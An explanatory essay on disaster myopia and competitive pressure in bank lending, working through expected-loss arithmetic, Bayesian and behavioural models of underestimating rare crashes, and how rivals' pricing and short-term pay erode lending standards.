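# Disaster Myopia and the Competitive Erosion of Risk Standards in Banking Booms

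## How banks lend, and why rare large losses are hard to price

Banks tend to lend on easier terms as time passes since their last heavy losses. They check incomes less closely, accept less collateral and charge less for the risk that many borrowers will default at once. In a 2017 talk, *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, the economist Richard Herring paired two observations about lending: "The worst of loans are made in the best of times", and no loan officer means to make a bad loan.

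There are two competing explanations for why banks relax their lending standards during booms. The first is disaster myopia, in which lenders come to underestimate the risk of rare, ruinous losses as the last one recedes into the past. The second is that lenders recognize the danger but lend anyway because competition, bonuses and the prospect of a rescue discourage caution. The difference matters for efforts to restrain them, since better information can correct a mistaken belief but does little to change the behavior of lenders who already understand the risk. The same question now arises about developers of advanced AI, who also face competition and write their own safety rules against disasters larger than any they have seen.

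### What a bank earns, and what it expects to lose

A bank borrows money, mostly from depositors, and lends it at a higher rate. Its net interest margin is the interest it collects minus the interest it pays, as a share of the loans and other assets that earn interest. In the United States, banks whose deposits are insured by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) collected $1,243 billion of interest in 2025 and paid $504 billion, for a margin of 3.30 per cent, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025*. Banks use that margin and their fees to cover staff, premises, tax and bad loans.

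Some borrowers default every year, and a bank can forecast roughly how many. The standard formula appears in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a guide from the body in which national supervisors agree common rules on bank capital:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default

Exposure at default is the amount outstanding when the borrower stops paying. Loss given default is the share of that amount that the bank never recovers, even after selling the collateral. If a bank has lent 100 and expects 1.5 per cent of it to default within the year and 40 per cent of the defaulted amount to be lost, its expected loss is 0.015 × 100 × 0.4, or 0.6.

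Banks treat this as a running cost and build it into the interest rate. They also make provisions, which are deductions from the current year's income that go into a reserve for loans likely to fail. When a bank gives up on a loan, it charges the loan off against the reserve. American banks set aside $93 billion in provisions in 2025, charged off 0.62 per cent of their loans after recoveries, and ended the year with $222 billion in reserve against $13.5 trillion of loans. Such losses are fairly easy to price because they are regular. From 2019 to 2025, which includes the pandemic, the yearly charge-off rate recorded by the FDIC stayed between 0.25 and 0.68 per cent.

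Reserves cover losses in an average year. For a much worse year, a bank needs equity capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. A bank with 100 of loans might have 92 of deposits and other debt, and 8 of equity. If it loses 5 more than its income and reserves can cover, the owners still have 3 and the depositors lose nothing. If that excess loss is more than 8, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

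Leverage is the ratio of assets to equity, here 12.5 to 1, and it multiplies both gains and losses. American banks, with about 10 of equity per 100 of assets, earned 1.20 per cent on their assets in 2025 and 11.82 per cent on their equity. Owners therefore have a reason to hold as little equity as supervisors and creditors will allow. The Basel Committee accepts that holding enough equity to survive the loss of every loan would tie up money that has better uses. It also observes that the market will not support interest rates high enough to cover all of the peak losses, so banks need equity to absorb the rest.

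### A bank with one rare, ruinous loss

Suppose that bank also has a hidden weakness. Each year there is a 4 per cent chance that a large shock, such as a property crash, costs it 20 per 100 of loans on top of its ordinary losses. The bank still has only 8 of equity per 100 of loans, so the shock would wipe out the owners' equity and leave losses of 12 for depositors, other creditors or the deposit insurer.

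Averaged over many years, the shock costs 0.04 × 20, or 0.8 a year per 100 of loans. The bank would have to add 0.8 percentage points to its lending rates to break even on it. This addition, the disaster premium, is more than American banks charged off in total per 100 of loans in 2025.

If the bank leaves out the premium and earns 1 per 100 of loans in a calm year, after costs, ordinary losses and tax, its accounts show a return of 12.5 per cent on equity, which most bankers would be happy with. Deducting the average cost of the shock, whoever bears it, reduces the profit to 0.2, or 2.5 per cent on equity. The calm year's accounts don't distinguish this bank from one that earns the same profit without exposure to the shock.

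Herring attributes much of the problem to this yearly accounting. A line of business with rare losses can look exceptionally profitable for many years, and competitors who see the profits conclude that it is safe and move in. Thin provisions then inflate reported profit, which encourages still more lending. Setting money aside for the shock would help, but at 0.8 a year, ignoring interest, the fund would take 25 years to reach 20. Accountants also dislike attesting to losses that nobody can yet verify, and tax authorities dislike allowing deductions for them. Managers, who may believe that their pay depends on steady earnings growth, generally prefer to provision too little. Banks also don't let profits from calm years build up as equity. American banks, for example, paid out $235 billion of the $296 billion they earned in 2025.

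### What a long calm can teach

The example bank has a 0.96 chance of getting through any one year without the shock. If the years are independent, its chance of getting through 25 of them is 0.96 to the power 25, or about 0.36, even though it faces ruin once in 25 years on average. A banker who spends 45 years there has a 16 per cent chance of never meeting the shock. *Murphy's Law and a banking career*, an essay from the Washington think tank R Street, puts the chance of at least one crisis in a 45-year career at 90 per cent, assuming a 5 per cent chance each year.

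A run of calm years does carry some information about a bank's risk. A safer bank, whose yearly chance of the same loss is 1 per cent, would get through 25 years unharmed with probability 0.78, a little over twice the probability for the example bank. Someone who began with no idea which of the two banks they were looking at should, after 25 quiet years, raise the probability that it is the safer one from 50 to about 68 per cent. That still leaves nearly one chance in three that it is the dangerous one. The example bank would need 74 calm years before its record became so unlikely (less than one chance in twenty) that a statistician would ordinarily reject the 4 per cent figure.

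Years without bank failures can come when risk is high. R Street notes that no American bank failed in 2005 or 2006, at the peak of the housing bubble. The FDIC also counts no failures in 2021 or 2022, followed by five in 2023. The arithmetic above is also optimistic in assuming that the yearly chance stays constant. If quiet years encourage riskier lending, that chance rises with each year that passes without a large loss.

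A longer record would help lenders estimate the probability of some hazards. Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, give the example of a plain that floods once in 25 years on average. If the land and climate stay much the same, several centuries of records will give a good estimate, however rare the floods. They call a probability known with complete confidence pure risk, and one about which nothing is known pure uncertainty. The flood is near pure risk, but economic shocks are near pure uncertainty because the economy changes between shocks. The banks, loans and laws that produced the last crash may no longer exist, so old crashes are weak evidence about the next one.

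Even in a stable economy, lenders would have too little data on rare large losses. *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, argues that history is too short to estimate precisely how bad the worst outcomes would be when officials refer to "1-in-X-year" events. Pooling data from many banks helps less than one might hope, because a property crash hits them together. R Street counts 3,464 failures of American financial institutions since 1982, but they are concentrated in a few crisis periods. For a shock common to all banks, the number of crisis periods is closer to the true sample size than the number of failures.

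### Three ways for standards to fall

Lending standards are the conditions a lender sets for a loan. These are proof of income, collateral, the interest rate and covenants. Covenants are promises in the loan contract, such as keeping debt below some multiple of earnings, that let the lender step in early if the borrower weakens. Standards move with the credit cycle. In an expansion, few borrowers default, profits rise, lending grows and banks ease their standards. After heavy losses, banks have less equity to support lending, and they tighten standards. Supervisors find it hard to counter the upswing because, as Herring says, they struggle to restrain a very profitable bank with few realised losses, even when they believe it is growing more vulnerable.

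The FDIC (2026) reported in August that American bank lending had grown 6.8 per cent in a year while the charge-off rate fell from the previous quarter. Both a healthy economy and the early part of a bad boom would produce those figures, so rapid growth with low losses does not prove that lending standards are lax.

Even when loan terms have clearly eased, the cause may be hard to identify. Suppose the example bank used to charge the full disaster premium of 0.8 and now charges 0.2. Its risk estimate may have fallen. Its risk tolerance may have risen, so that it knowingly accepts the same risk for a smaller premium. Or its policy may be unchanged, but managers approve exceptions to it.

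| What changed | Yearly chance the bank believes in | Premium its policy demands | Premium it charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lower risk estimate | 1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Higher risk tolerance | 4% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weaker enforcement | 4% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The borrower gets the same bargain in the last three rows, and the bank runs the same danger.

Equity raises the same problem. In Herring's account, a bank's board sets its capital by deciding how much of the distribution of possible losses to cover. A board that wants an A credit rating needs enough capital to survive 99.97 per cent of yearly outcomes. A board that accepts a BB rating, which corresponds to a default rate of 1.32 per cent a year, can hold about a third less. The board can therefore cut capital by tolerating more risk, but it can also do so while keeping its A target if its analysts assign lower probabilities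 to large losses.

Any rule that fixes only the tolerance has this weakness. Under the Basel II rules, supervisors set the standard at 99.9 per cent, so that losses should exceed capital about once in a thousand years, but they let qualifying banks supply their own estimates of how often borrowers default. If the example bank applied the 99.9 per cent standard honestly, it would need capital of at least 20 to absorb the shock. With capital of 8, it can meet the standard only if its model omits the shock or puts its probability below one in a thousand.

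### Two explanations, and how to tell them apart

In the disaster-myopia account, which Guttentag and Herring introduced in the 1980s, lenders lower their estimate of the chance of a rare large loss as quiet years pass. The loss becomes harder to imagine each year, until they ignore it entirely. They cut the premium and take on more debt because they sincerely believe that the danger has shrunk and that they can carry more loans without a greater chance of insolvency. They would happily keep their own savings in the bank's shares. If this account is right, their standards should slip as time passes since the last disaster, even without pressure from rivals or the prospect of government help.

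Competition can erode lending standards even when lenders judge the odds correctly. A lender that insists on 0.8 loses the customer to one that asks for 0.2, and must then, as Herring describes it, either lend for less than it thinks the risk is worth or leave the market. Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, was describing this kind of pressure in 2007 when he said that one had to dance while the music played. Bonuses and expected rescues also weaken standards. A loan officer whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may well have changed jobs before the shock arrives, and the owners of the example bank stand to lose only 8 of the 20. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that expected government help, or pay tied to short-term results, can lead to excessive exposure even among people whose estimates are unbiased. If this explanation is right, standards should fall when new lenders enter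 the market or bonuses get steeper, even when people clearly remember the last crash.

The best evidence would therefore measure what bankers believed separately from what they did. Internal forecasts and memoranda can show how likely a bank's staff thought a crash was at the time. Their private investments are less direct evidence, since people who saw a crash coming had reason to sell. Experiments can vary subjects' pay while holding the odds of a loss fixed, or vary how recently subjects experienced a loss while holding pay fixed. Market prices help when investors have no guarantee, because a bondholder who expects no rescue and still demands almost no premium for disaster risk has probably underestimated that risk too.

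Losses alone are weak evidence of disaster myopia. If the example bank fails in its twenty-sixth year, the failure is compatible with a yearly chance of either 4 per cent or 1 per cent, and it doesn't show what the managers believed. Guttentag and Herring acknowledge that nobody can demonstrate that exposure to a shock of unknown probability was excessive, even after the shock has come, so nobody can strictly prove disaster myopia. They propose to identify it by its symptoms, as doctors did with diseases whose causes they had not yet found. One symptom is missing information, since a bank that has never added up its exposure to a shock has probably never thought about the shock. Missing information is a reasonable sign of neglect but weak evidence of the reason for it because, by their own account, managers whose pay depends on the short term have little interest in finding out, and a bank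 that expects a rescue has less need to know.

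## Theory: how lenders come to underestimate rare disasters

Guttentag and Herring first set out the disaster-myopia hypothesis in a 1984 paper on credit rationing, and applied it to international banks two years later. They wanted to explain how a bank can drift towards ruin without any of its managers deciding to take more risk. They attributed this to two ordinary habits of mind, which experience seldom corrects because the hazard is so rare.

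### How the estimate falls

Lenders have to use their judgement to estimate the chance of a property crash. No theory of crashes is reliable enough to give the probability in advance, as one can for a fair coin, and past crashes are weak evidence in a changing economy. Statistical models don't remove the need for judgement. Herring (1999), in *Credit Risk and Financial Instability*, argued that credit risk models perform well on frequent losses but are poorly suited to the rare, severe ones that most threaten the financial system.

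The availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified in experiments, is the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. It works well enough for common events. A bank that sees car loans default every month will have a fair idea of the default rate. But recent events are easier to recall than old ones, so a lender's estimate of the chance of a crash falls as memories of the last one fade, even if the true chance hasn't changed.

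Under the threshold heuristic, which comes from the work of the economist Herbert Simon, people treat a probability as zero once it drops below some low level, because attention is scarce. Herring considers this habit crucial to rational decisions, since nobody could plan for every conceivable catastrophe. Speaking in 2017, three years before Covid-19, he gave a meteor collision, a nuclear holocaust and a global pandemic as examples of dangers that people leave out of their decisions.

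A bank may ignore a possible loss because its probability is below the threshold, even though the loss would be large enough to matter. The example bank from the previous section faces a 4 per cent yearly chance of losing 20 per 100 of loans. Suppose its managers come out of a crash believing that the chance is 8 per cent, and that they ignore anything below 1 per cent. At first they demand a disaster premium of 1.6. When their estimate has fallen to 4 per cent they demand 0.8, which is correct, and at 2 per cent they demand 0.4. Once the estimate falls below 1 per cent, the premium drops from 0.2 to zero.

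For example, Herring told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, that after a long period with few problems, property lenders feel able to cut premiums and fees "without taking greater risk".

A bank that misjudged car loans would soon learn from its losses, but one that ignores the risk of a rare shock may survive for decades and take business from more careful rivals in the meantime. For this reason, Guttentag and Herring reject the argument that market discipline forces lenders to hold correct beliefs. Supervisors may not correct lenders' mistakes either. Herring writes in *Banking Disasters*, an article on American bank failures, that the people who should restrain banks are likely to share the same biases.

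After a shock, lenders find another disaster easy to imagine, so they overestimate its probability. They raise premiums sharply, refuse some borrowers and cut their own leverage. If calm returns, their estimate begins to fall again. Disaster myopia therefore predicts that lenders charge too little for risk before a crash and too much afterwards. A simple explanation based on bailouts does not predict the overcharging, since a lender who expects a rescue has no reason to overcharge after a crash. However, a bank that has lost much of its equity would also tighten credit, so tight credit after a crash is only weak evidence of exaggerated fear.

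### Why managers don't find out

Information could correct the estimate, but collecting it costs money and attention. Guttentag and Herring name three conditions that make managers less willing to pay for it:

- They believe that they can reduce their exposure quickly and cheaply if the danger rises.
- They expect the government to protect the bank from the full effect of a shock.
- Their pay depends on short-term results.

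Banks try to ensure a quick exit mainly by lending for short periods. In its annual report for 1981, the year before the international debt crisis broke, Citibank said that shorter loans carried less country risk because the bank could adjust its exposure as conditions changed. This policy depends on bankers seeing trouble coming in time to leave. If they can, they have little reason to estimate the chance of a disaster several years away.

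Even with good warning, lenders can't all get their money back by refusing to renew their loans, although any one of them might. Assuming that they all can because one can is the fallacy of composition. Suppose ten banks have each lent 10 to the same borrower for three months at a time, and the borrower has 15 in cash. The first bank to refuse renewal gets its 10 back. The second gets 5, and the other eight get nothing unless somebody makes the borrower a new loan. Each bank was right that it could leave within three months if the others stayed, but they can't all leave, because together they hold 100 of loans against 15 of cash.

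Guttentag and Herring add that banks trying to exit early may make it impossible to do so. When well-informed banks try to pass their loans to other lenders, those lenders are likely to lose confidence in the borrower too. The borrower then can't repay everyone, and three-month loans become loans of indefinite length.

Expected government help and short-term pay are harder to fit into a theory of mistaken belief, because they also encourage risky lending by people who judge the odds correctly. A loan officer whose bonus gives no reason to study a hazard may sincerely believe that it is negligible, but this is hardly a pure error of judgement, since the officer's pay helped produce the belief. Such incentives also limit what better information can achieve, because managers may not want to use it.

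Similar reasoning explains why banks herd. A bank that takes the same risks as its rivals can draw comfort from their apparent agreement, and it is more likely to receive help if they all fail together. Herring often quotes John Maynard Keynes on the "sound" banker who, when he is ruined, is ruined "in a conventional way along with his fellows". Banks can follow their rivals for either reason even if none of them has estimated the risk.

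Once a bank has built up a large exposure, its managers may resist evidence that the danger has grown. Guttentag and Herring attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of learning that a past decision may have been wrong. People reduce this discomfort by ignoring the evidence or by adjusting their other beliefs until the decision looks sensible again. Guttentag and Herring expect only a major shock to reliably change bankers' minds. They note that dissonance doesn't show that the original decision was careless, because well-founded decisions can go wrong too.

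### Falling estimates and sound learning

A lender who reasoned perfectly would also lower the estimated probability of a disaster during a calm. Such a lender would be a Bayesian, who starts with an opinion about a probability and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Guttentag and Herring concede in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, a Bayesian behaves in the same way as someone who relies on the availability heuristic.

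The Beta distribution, which has two parameters, is a convenient way to write down such an opinion. Beta(1, 24) amounts to having seen 1 disaster year and 24 calm ones, so its mean is 1/25, or 4 per cent. Each disaster year adds one to the first parameter, and each calm year adds one to the second. After 25 more calm years the opinion is Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the next year brings a disaster, it becomes Beta(2, 49), with a mean of 2/51, or about 3.9 per cent.

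If the example bank followed this rule, it would cut its disaster premium from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 25 quiet years, then raise it back to almost 0.8 after the crash. To an outside observer, this would look very much like disaster myopia.

The Bayesian's estimate falls more and more slowly, taking 75 calm years to reach 1 per cent and 975 to reach 0.1 per cent, and it never reaches zero. After one disaster it returns to just below where it began, whereas the myopic lender's estimate jumps above the true value.

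How fast a lender's estimate falls is a poor test of its reasoning, because the speed depends on how firmly the lender held its initial estimate. A Beta(4, 96) prior has a mean of 4 per cent and is equivalent to a hundred years of experience, so 25 calm years lower the estimate only to 3.2 per cent. A Beta(0.25, 6) prior has the same mean but is equivalent to only about six years, so the same 25 years lower the estimate to 0.8 per cent. A lender whose estimate falls sharply in a boom may therefore be reasoning correctly from a vague prior.

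The estimate of 2 per cent is not a mistake merely because this particular bank's true chance is 4 per cent. Suppose there were thousands of hazards whose true probabilities followed a Beta(1, 24) distribution. Those that stayed quiet for 25 years would have an average probability of 2 per cent, so the Bayesian's estimate would be too low for some and too high for others, but correct on average.

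If the hazard is stable, a lender should estimate it from the number of past disasters, regardless of their order. Suppose two countries each have a hundred-year record with two crashes. In the first country both happened long ago, and in the second both happened in the past decade. A lender who began with a Beta(1, 24) prior for the annual chance of a crash should put next year's chance at 3/125, or 2.4 per cent, in both countries. A myopic lender, who judges risk by how easily crashes come to mind, will be much more frightened in the second.

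If the economy keeps changing, recent years deserve more weight, but a long calm then proves less. If old evidence loses a tenth of its value every year, a calm of any length counts for at most ten years of evidence, and an estimated probability of disaster that began at 4 per cent levels off at 1/35, or about 2.9 per cent. Bankers often dismiss an old crash by arguing that the world has changed since. In the 1970s, for example, they could point out that the International Monetary Fund had not existed during the defaults of the 1930s. A banker who makes that argument should also discount the quiet years before the change, because discarding only the disasters is an error whatever the true probability.

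A long calm is also good evidence only about the kind of lending done during it. Twenty-five good years of loans to borrowers with proven incomes and large deposits are weak evidence about loans to borrowers with neither. A bank that loosens its standards because its past loans performed well is relying on the record of safer loans than the ones it now makes.

### Neglected risks

Two later theories start from a different mental habit, which Kahneman and Tversky called representativeness. People tend to exaggerate how common a group's distinctive traits are. For example, about 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, against 1 per cent of people worldwide, and this difference leads people to overestimate how many Irish people have it.

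Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, apply this to an investor who sees a run of good news. An asset will pay either a high or a low amount. The investor assigns a probability to each and revises it by a rule of the same form as in the Beta example, but also multiplies the odds of whichever outcome has just become relatively less likely by a factor δ between 0 and 1. The investor is an ordinary Bayesian when δ is 1 and forgets that outcome entirely when δ is 0, the case the same three economists modelled in 2012.

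Suppose the low payoff starts with a probability of 20 per cent, and then four pieces of good news arrive. A Bayesian would now put it at 0.2/5, or 4 per cent. With δ at 0.25, the investor puts it at 0.05/4.85, or about 1 per cent. This gap can have large effects if investors face a limit, such as a rule against holding debt with more than a 2 per cent chance of default. The Bayesian will buy only debt that is safe even if the payoff is low, while the other investor will pay a high price for much riskier debt, which borrowers will issue.

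The bust comes from the same habit. In the extreme case where δ is 0, an investor who now receives one piece of bad news along with 30 pieces of good news remains certain of the high payoff, because the Bayesian's probability of the low payoff falls from 4 to 3.3 per cent. If the bad news arrives with only 20 pieces of good news, that probability instead rises from 4 to 4.6 per cent. The low payoff then becomes the representative one, and the investor becomes certain of it. Gennaioli and colleagues acknowledge that the swing is this extreme only because δ is 0. They see the milder pattern in 2008, when investors reacted little to the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns and then panicked after Lehman Brothers failed.

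Unlike Guttentag and Herring's shocks, the neglected loss needn't be rare. In the example, it began with a probability of one in five. The theory can therefore explain crises that happen fairly often and still surprise investors.

### Diagnostic expectations

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, turned representativeness into a general rule for forecasts:

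diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − last period's rational forecast)

The rational forecast is the best one possible with the information available at the time. The term in brackets is the news, and θ measures how strongly people overreact to it, with 0 meaning no overreaction.

Suppose good news raises the best forecast of next year's economic growth from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. With θ at 0.5, people expect 2.5 per cent. If the following period brings no surprises, the news term is zero and their forecast loses the extra half-point, returning to the rational one. Lenders then widen credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones, and borrowers invest less. In this model, a credit boom can therefore end without any bad news, because the news has stopped getting better.

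The formula concerns average outcomes, but excessive optimism about the average also sharply lowers the perceived probability of disaster. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and call anything more than two standard deviations below the expected outcome a disaster. Its probability is 2.275 per cent. If excessive optimism shifts the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the perceived probability falls to 0.135 per cent, a drop of 94 per cent. In an economy twice as volatile, the same shift would be only half a standard deviation, and the perceived probability would fall to 0.62 per cent, a drop of 73 per cent. Mild good news therefore lowers the perceived probability of disaster most when the economy is stable.

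Bordalo and colleagues point out that their investors exaggerate one tail of the distribution and neglect the other. After good news, they underestimate the chance of a crash and overestimate the chance of very large gains. In the 2012 model, by contrast, investors simply neglected unlikely events.

For Guttentag and Herring, every quiet year makes the next crash harder to imagine. In the basic diagnostic model, by contrast, people compare the present only with what they knew one period earlier, so an expected calm contains no news and doesn't distort their beliefs. The danger comes after conditions have improved by more than people expected. Under this model, a country could be at risk two years into a surprising recovery but at little risk after twenty uneventful years.

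### Crediting the bankers

Lenders might also remember the last crash clearly but believe that today's bankers would handle it better. Thakor (2011) built a theory on this possibility in *Success-Driven Skill Inferences and Financial Crises*. In his model, nobody knows whether loans are repaid because of bankers' skill or luck, but everyone starts out thinking that skill probably matters. A run of good results then raises their opinion of the bankers.

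Suppose that half of all bankers are talented and their loans always succeed, while an untalented banker's loans succeed 80 per cent of the time. If results depend on skill, ten successes in a row raise the probability that a banker is talented from 50 to about 90 per cent. The expected failure rate on that banker's next loan falls from 10 to about 2 per cent. Investors become willing to finance riskier loans, and more banks start to make them. Each new bank is also a possible buyer of the others' loans, so the loans become easier to sell, which attracts still more banks.

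Now suppose investors learn that results on the present loans depend on luck after all. The bankers' records become worthless as a guide, and the expected failure rate jumps from 2 per cent back to 10 per cent, though no borrower has yet missed a payment. Investors withdraw their money, the market for loans dries up, and a crisis begins with little warning.

Thakor's model does not depend on irrationality or badly designed pay. Regulators and rating agencies see the same results as bankers and draw the same conclusion, so they don't object. Thakor infers that limits on bankers' pay and closer monitoring would do little to prevent such crises. He also suggests that recoveries may be slow because bankers think so poorly of their own ability after a crisis that they hesitate to make even fairly safe loans, although investors are again willing to fund them.

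Two of Thakor's papers differ on whether this is sound learning or a bias. In *The highs and the lows* (2016), people rationally raise their estimates of bankers' skill. In *Lending Booms, Smart Bankers, and Financial Crises* (2015), they rely on the availability heuristic, overestimate bankers' skill and underestimate the role of luck. Profitable years lead to riskier lending in both papers, so one can't tell from a boom alone which assumption is true.

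The theories differ more clearly in what should happen during an uneventful calm, and in what should make lenders fearful again.

| Theory | During a long calm with no surprises | What raises the estimate again |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learning | It falls ever more slowly and never reaches zero | Any bad news, in proportion to its weight |
| Disaster myopia | It falls until lenders treat it as zero | A severe shock, after which it overshoots |
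| Neglected risks | Lenders keep underweighting the loss while good news continues | Bad news, but only once enough has accumulated; it then overshoots |
| Diagnostic expectations | It stays close to the rational estimate | Any bad news, at once and by too much; after a boom, merely the end of good news |
| Inferred skill | It falls for bankers with good records | Evidence that their good results were luck |

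### Whether anyone can prove it

Guttentag and Herring call a bank's exposure excessive when its policies rest on an underestimate of the probability of a shock. Proving that exposure is excessive would therefore require knowing the true probability, and they concede that such proof is difficult.

Even a crash is only weak evidence of how risky a bank was. After 25 calm years, the undecided observer in the previous section still saw a 32 per cent chance that the bank was the dangerous one. If the shock arrives in the twenty-sixth year, that rises to about 65 per cent. This leaves about a one-in-three chance that the bank was the safe kind and had bad luck, so the crash would not prove that managers who had said 1 per cent all along were wrong.

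The history of a whole industry can be just as ambiguous. American savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, lent at fixed rates for up to 30 years and funded themselves with short-term deposits. A sharp rise in interest rates could therefore ruin them, but the arrangement was profitable for more than twenty years after the Second World War. From 1966 a series of worsening spikes in interest rates eroded their net worth, yet they let their capital decline throughout the 1970s. Herring finds this consistent with disaster myopia. He also describes accounts that left out the falling value of old mortgages, bonuses paid on the overstated profits, and new competition from money market funds. These could have produced much of the decline without any misjudgement of the odds. Cognitive dissonance also fits the episode better than fading memory does, because the industry was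 receiving repeated warnings.

The moral hazard that followed is easier to diagnose. It can be recognised without knowing anyone's estimate of the odds, because the balance sheet shows who would gain from a gamble and who would pay for it. By 1983 many of the associations were insolvent. Herring estimates that the authorities could have dealt with them for about $25 billion, but they waited. Managers with no capital left to protect gambled on very risky ventures, and losses from bad assets came to about $140 billion.

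The best way to tell bias from bad luck is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster who makes good use of the available information shouldn't make errors that could have been predicted from it. Bordalo and colleagues examined a survey in which about 40 financial institutions forecast the credit spread on medium-grade American corporate bonds from 1999 to 2014. Each additional percentage point in the past year's spread was followed by a spread 0.39 points higher over the next year, but the forecasters expected it to be 0.65 points higher. They were too optimistic when spreads were low, notably from 2005 to 2008, and too pessimistic when spreads were high.

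Overreaction to news would produce this pattern, and because the pattern appears in stated beliefs, bonuses and bailouts can't explain it so easily. But the survey covers only 64 quarters, and the 2008 crisis dominates them. Even sensible forecasts made just before a shock that large will look too optimistic. The paper acknowledges that it has too little data for a stringent test. The forecasters were also predicting ordinary movements in spreads, so their errors don't directly show how likely they thought a disaster was.

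Lending figures are even weaker evidence, because lenders who judge the risks accurately can also produce a boom followed by a crisis. *Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2018) models banks that make the best use of their franchise value, which is what the right to stay in business is worth to the owners. That value changes over the business cycle, and banks have less incentive to make risky loans when it is higher.

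An observer can sometimes show that a lender reasoned badly without knowing the true probability of ruin. A bank that discards old crashes as evidence but keeps old calm years has made a mistake whether the chance of ruin is 4 per cent or 1 per cent. A group of banks whose plans all depend on getting out first has also made a mistake. Bank memoranda may reveal such errors, but they are less likely to settle whether a bank that weighed the evidence carefully and arrived at 1 per cent should have arrived at 4. Supervisors face the same difficulty before the crash, since they have no objective figure to show a healthy bank that disagrees with them.

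## Theory: why competition lowers standards even among lenders who see the danger

A lender who judges the odds of a crash correctly may still have to choose between lending too cheaply and losing customers. The choice is harder when rivals charge less.

### What each lender needs to charge

The example bank's full disaster premium is 0.8 per 100 of loans, but its owners can lose only their equity of 8. If they care only about their own money, they need a premium of 0.04 × 8, or 0.32. A myopic rival that treats the chance of disaster as zero needs no premium. On a $1 million loan, the borrower would pay $8,000 a year for the full premium, $3,200 for one that covers only the owners' losses, and no premium at the myopic bank.

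The gap of 0.48 is the average yearly loss to depositors, other creditors and the deposit insurer, who would bear 12 of the 20. If creditors were uninsured and saw the danger, they would demand that 0.48 in extra interest, and the owners would have to charge borrowers the full 0.8. So limited liability makes loans cheaper only when the people who fund the bank don't charge for the risk, because they are insured, expect a rescue or are myopic themselves.

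If all lenders saw the danger and bore the whole loss, competition would push the disaster premium down to 0.8 but no further, because anyone charging less would lose money on average. The premium falls below that only if some lenders misjudge the odds or leave part of the loss to others. Every other lender then has to compete with their prices, whatever it believes about the danger.

If the example bank sets aside 0.8 a year without charging borrowers for it, its return on equity falls by 0.8/8, or 10 percentage points. The table shows its options, assuming that a bank earns 1 per 100 of loans in a calm year before any premium, and that 60 of every 100 borrowers leave if it charges more than its rivals.

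| Rivals' premium | The bank's choice | Loans it keeps | Profit after any reserve | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Charge 0.8 and reserve it | 100 | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| 0 | Charge 0.8 and reserve it | 40 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 0 | Charge nothing, reserve 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 0 | Charge nothing, reserve nothing | 100 | 1.0 | 12.5% until the shock |

A bank that loses 60 per cent of its borrowers could restore its return by handing 60 per cent of its equity back to its owners, but that amounts to leaving most of the market. It could also wait for the crash and then buy its ruined rivals cheaply. But there is a 66 per cent chance that no shock comes in the next ten years, and that is a long time for a board to defend a return of 5 per cent while competitors report 12.5 per cent.

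### Why competition can reward a rare mistake

Under competition, lenders suffer much sooner for misjudging common losses than for misjudging rare ones. The example bank's hazard costs an average of 0.8 per 100 of loans a year, and so does a hazard that costs 1.6 in half of all years. A lender that ignores the common hazard has about a 3 per cent chance of getting through five years without a loss, compared with 82 per cent for a lender that ignores the rare one.

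Guttentag and Herring concluded from this that competition may drive prudent institutions out of the market. How fast that happens depends on where new equity comes from. Suppose myopic banks start with a tenth of all lending, every bank reinvests its reported profits, and the market price includes no disaster premium. The myopic banks grow by 12.5 per cent a year and the careful ones, which still set aside 0.8, by 2.5 per cent. The myopic banks would take about 24 years to reach half the market, roughly the average wait for the shock. They would get there much sooner if outside investors put their money where reported returns are highest.

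Guttentag and Herring describe a second effect, which works through equity. High reported profits attract new lenders, who push down margins. Existing banks can protect their return on equity for a time by holding less equity. If entry cuts the example bank's profit from 1 to 0.6, its return falls from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent, and it can restore the 12.5 per cent return by cutting its equity from 8 to 4.8. When its competitors do the same, the lower level of equity becomes the norm on which all of them base their prices, and they have to cut equity again to protect their returns when margins next fall.

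This can happen even if the owners know the odds. With only 4.8 to lose, they need a premium of 0.19 instead of 0.32, so they can charge less, which squeezes margins again. Guttentag and Herring note that managers who don't care about the long run can justify thinner equity the same way myopic managers do, by pointing to shrinking margins and to what other banks are doing.

### Managers who hide bad loans while rivals report profits

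Managers' interests also matter. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, asks why credit policy seems to swing with the state of the economy. A bank that maximised profit should follow the same rule in good years and bad, lending to every borrower whose project is worth more than it costs and to nobody else. Rajan's explanation is that managers are rational but have short horizons. They worry about how this year's results will affect their reputations, and they can hide a bad loan for a while by lending the borrower enough to keep up its payments.

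For example, suppose a manager can write off a failing loan today at a cost of 0.4 per 100 of the bank's loans, or keep lending to the borrower and lose 0.6 two years later. The bank would do better to write off the loan. But if rivals report returns of 12.5 per cent, the write-off cuts this bank's return to 7.5 per cent, and shareholders may conclude that its manager is worse than the others. So the manager keeps lending. In a year when every bank reports losses, shareholders blame the economy, and the manager can admit to the bad loan with little damage to their own reputation.

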